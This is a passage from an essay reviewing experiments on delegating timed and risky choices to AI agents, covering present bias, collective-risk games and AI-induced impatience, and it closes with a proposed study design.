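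All of these choices were between lotteries, not between outcomes at different dates. The experiment therefore shows how well an agent can learn someone's attitude to risk, but provides little evidence on whether it should learn from Sunday's instructions or Monday's behaviour. Ellis and Huang suggest future research on present bias, because it may make a person's true preference unclear.

In the booking example, their measure of success would favor an agent that ignored Sunday's instruction. An agent that had seen a year of Monday cancellations could predict the next one almost perfectly and would score close to 100 percent by never booking the class, while one that followed the instruction would score close to zero. A high match rate shows that an agent is faithful to the choices in the test, so the test's designer has to decide which choices to use.

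The model underlying the agent may matter too. Ellis and Huang gave some agents both the prompt and the past choices. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the prompt 67 percent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed it 49 percent of the time. If the same tendency extended to timed choices, an agent using one company's model could keep the class on Monday morning while an agent using another's cancelled it, even though the person had given both the same information.

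Some people don't want an agent to copy them. In another lottery experiment, Suraci, Cubitt and Starmer (*Trust in interactions with AI systems*) report that most people were willing to delegate to an algorithm that maximized the average payoff, but noticeably fewer delegated to one that tried to follow their past choices while avoiding obvious mistakes. Someone who regrets a string of cancellations might have even more reason to refuse such an agent.

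### What delegation does to the choice

People seem more willing to delegate choices about the future than about the present. Jang and Urminsky (2020), in *Entrusting Future to Others' Hands*, offered people a cookie, a muffin, or the option of leaving the choice to an algorithm, a friend or chance. More people gave up the choice when they would get the snack in two weeks than when they would get it immediately. Uncertainty about what they would want later explained about 30 percent of the difference. If this carries over to AI agents, people will delegate mostly when the outcome is far off and want to decide for themselves as it approaches, when their earlier and later instructions will conflict.

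Delegation can also work as a commitment if people can't change the agent once it starts. *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 460 people in groups of four. Each person started with 40 coins, and each group had ten rounds to pay 80 coins into a shared account. If a group fell short, its members faced a 50 percent chance of losing the coins they had kept. Some people chose their payment each round. Others programmed an agent at the start to respond to what the rest of the group paid, and couldn't change it during the game.

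When each payment had to be 0, 2 or 4 coins, groups with agents paid in more than the other groups. They averaged about 92 coins in the first game, well over the target, but reached the target no more often. When people could pay any whole number from 0 to 4, 91 percent of the groups playing for themselves succeeded, and groups with agents did significantly worse. Terrucha and colleagues trace many failures to small errors in the agents' programs that left a group just short of the target.

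A person playing directly would have noticed the shortfall and added a coin. The agents' groups suffered the same kind of loss as the ill person with a locked booking. However, the game doesn't test present bias, because participants collected their money only at the end. The agents prevented them from reacting to one another rather than from acting on their own later reluctance. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review covering collective-risk experiments of this kind, reports that most participants would have preferred to play for themselves, possibly because the gains were so unequal.

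An agent may also change how long a wait feels. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Time is shrinking in the eye of AI*, found that people made more impatient choices when they believed their adviser was an AI rather than a human. The researchers attribute this to people associating AI with speed, which makes any delay seem longer by comparison.

*Artificial intelligence makes consumers more impatient* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment in which people imagined booking a holiday and waited 20 seconds for a reply from either a chatbot or a human specialist. They then chose between a $30 rebate immediately and a $35 rebate in four weeks. Those who waited for the chatbot chose the immediate rebate more often. In other experiments, the effect disappeared when the AI answered instantly, when people heard that it was taking extra time to be thorough, or when the offer gave a calendar date instead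 of "one month".

These results concern impatience, and the rebate experiment can't show time inconsistency because one of the payments was always immediate. The effect also didn't always favour the present. People choosing a car loan with an AI's help preferred shorter loans with higher monthly payments, apparently because the years of repayment seemed longer. Li and colleagues also found shorter loans among customers of an online lending platform, but those customers may have differed from other borrowers in many ways.

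An agent that asks about a future booking could reasonably give the date and reply promptly. This is compatible with the advice to add a delay, because a waiting period gives people time to think about options they have already seen, whereas people in the chatbot experiment were waiting for an answer.

### The experiment nobody has run

The closest study of AI agents making timed choices for people seems to be *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025), which covered a single such choice. It asked 300 Americans how many tokens they would need in 60 days to give up 150 tokens in 30 days. Their average answer was 300. GPT-4o, answering for an unnamed user, would have waited for 175. Participants predicted on average that the AI would answer 282, so they expected it to be nearly as impatient as they were.

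Someone who let this agent choose between 150 tokens in 30 days and 200 tokens in 60 days would typically have had to wait for the larger payment, even though they would have chosen the earlier one themselves and expected the agent to do the same. The stakes were tiny, since 150 tokens were worth 15 cents. Both payments were also at least a month away, so the study can't show how an agent handles present bias.

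He and colleagues also show in theory that a better agent can do more harm because of such misjudgements. Suppose someone's loss is the square of how far a decision misses what they want, and they believe the agent misses by half as much as it really does. Learning enough to decide well themselves takes too much effort, so their alternative to delegating is a usual fallback that loses 1. If the agent misses by 2.1, they expect to lose about 1.1 by delegating, so they use the fallback. If an update cuts the miss to 1.9, they expect to lose about 0.9, so they delegate and actually lose about 3.6 instead of 1.

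No published experiment appears to have let people instruct an AI agent in advance and then cancel the instruction when the outcome was due. The closest human parallel is the study by De Oliveira and Jacobson, in which people scheduled tedious work for a friend or a stranger, but the recipients couldn't object when the work began.

An experiment could use the same kind of work. On Sunday, participants would tell an agent how many tasks to schedule for Monday morning and how many for the following week, with the same pay either way. The researchers would randomly assign each person's agent to follow the latest instruction, follow the first, charge a fee for changes, or ask in advance which instruction should prevail. On one morning in ten, chosen at random, the tasks would take twice as long as promised. These mornings would stand in for illness, so the researchers would know which changes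 of mind had a good reason.

A control group would reconsider their instructions a week before the work, to show how often people change them for other reasons. By the formula used for the film experiment, about 170 people per rule would be enough to detect a fall in cancellations from 50 to 35 percent. The researchers should also let participants choose a rule at the start and again after several weeks, to see whether people who kept cancelling had begun to ask for a lock.
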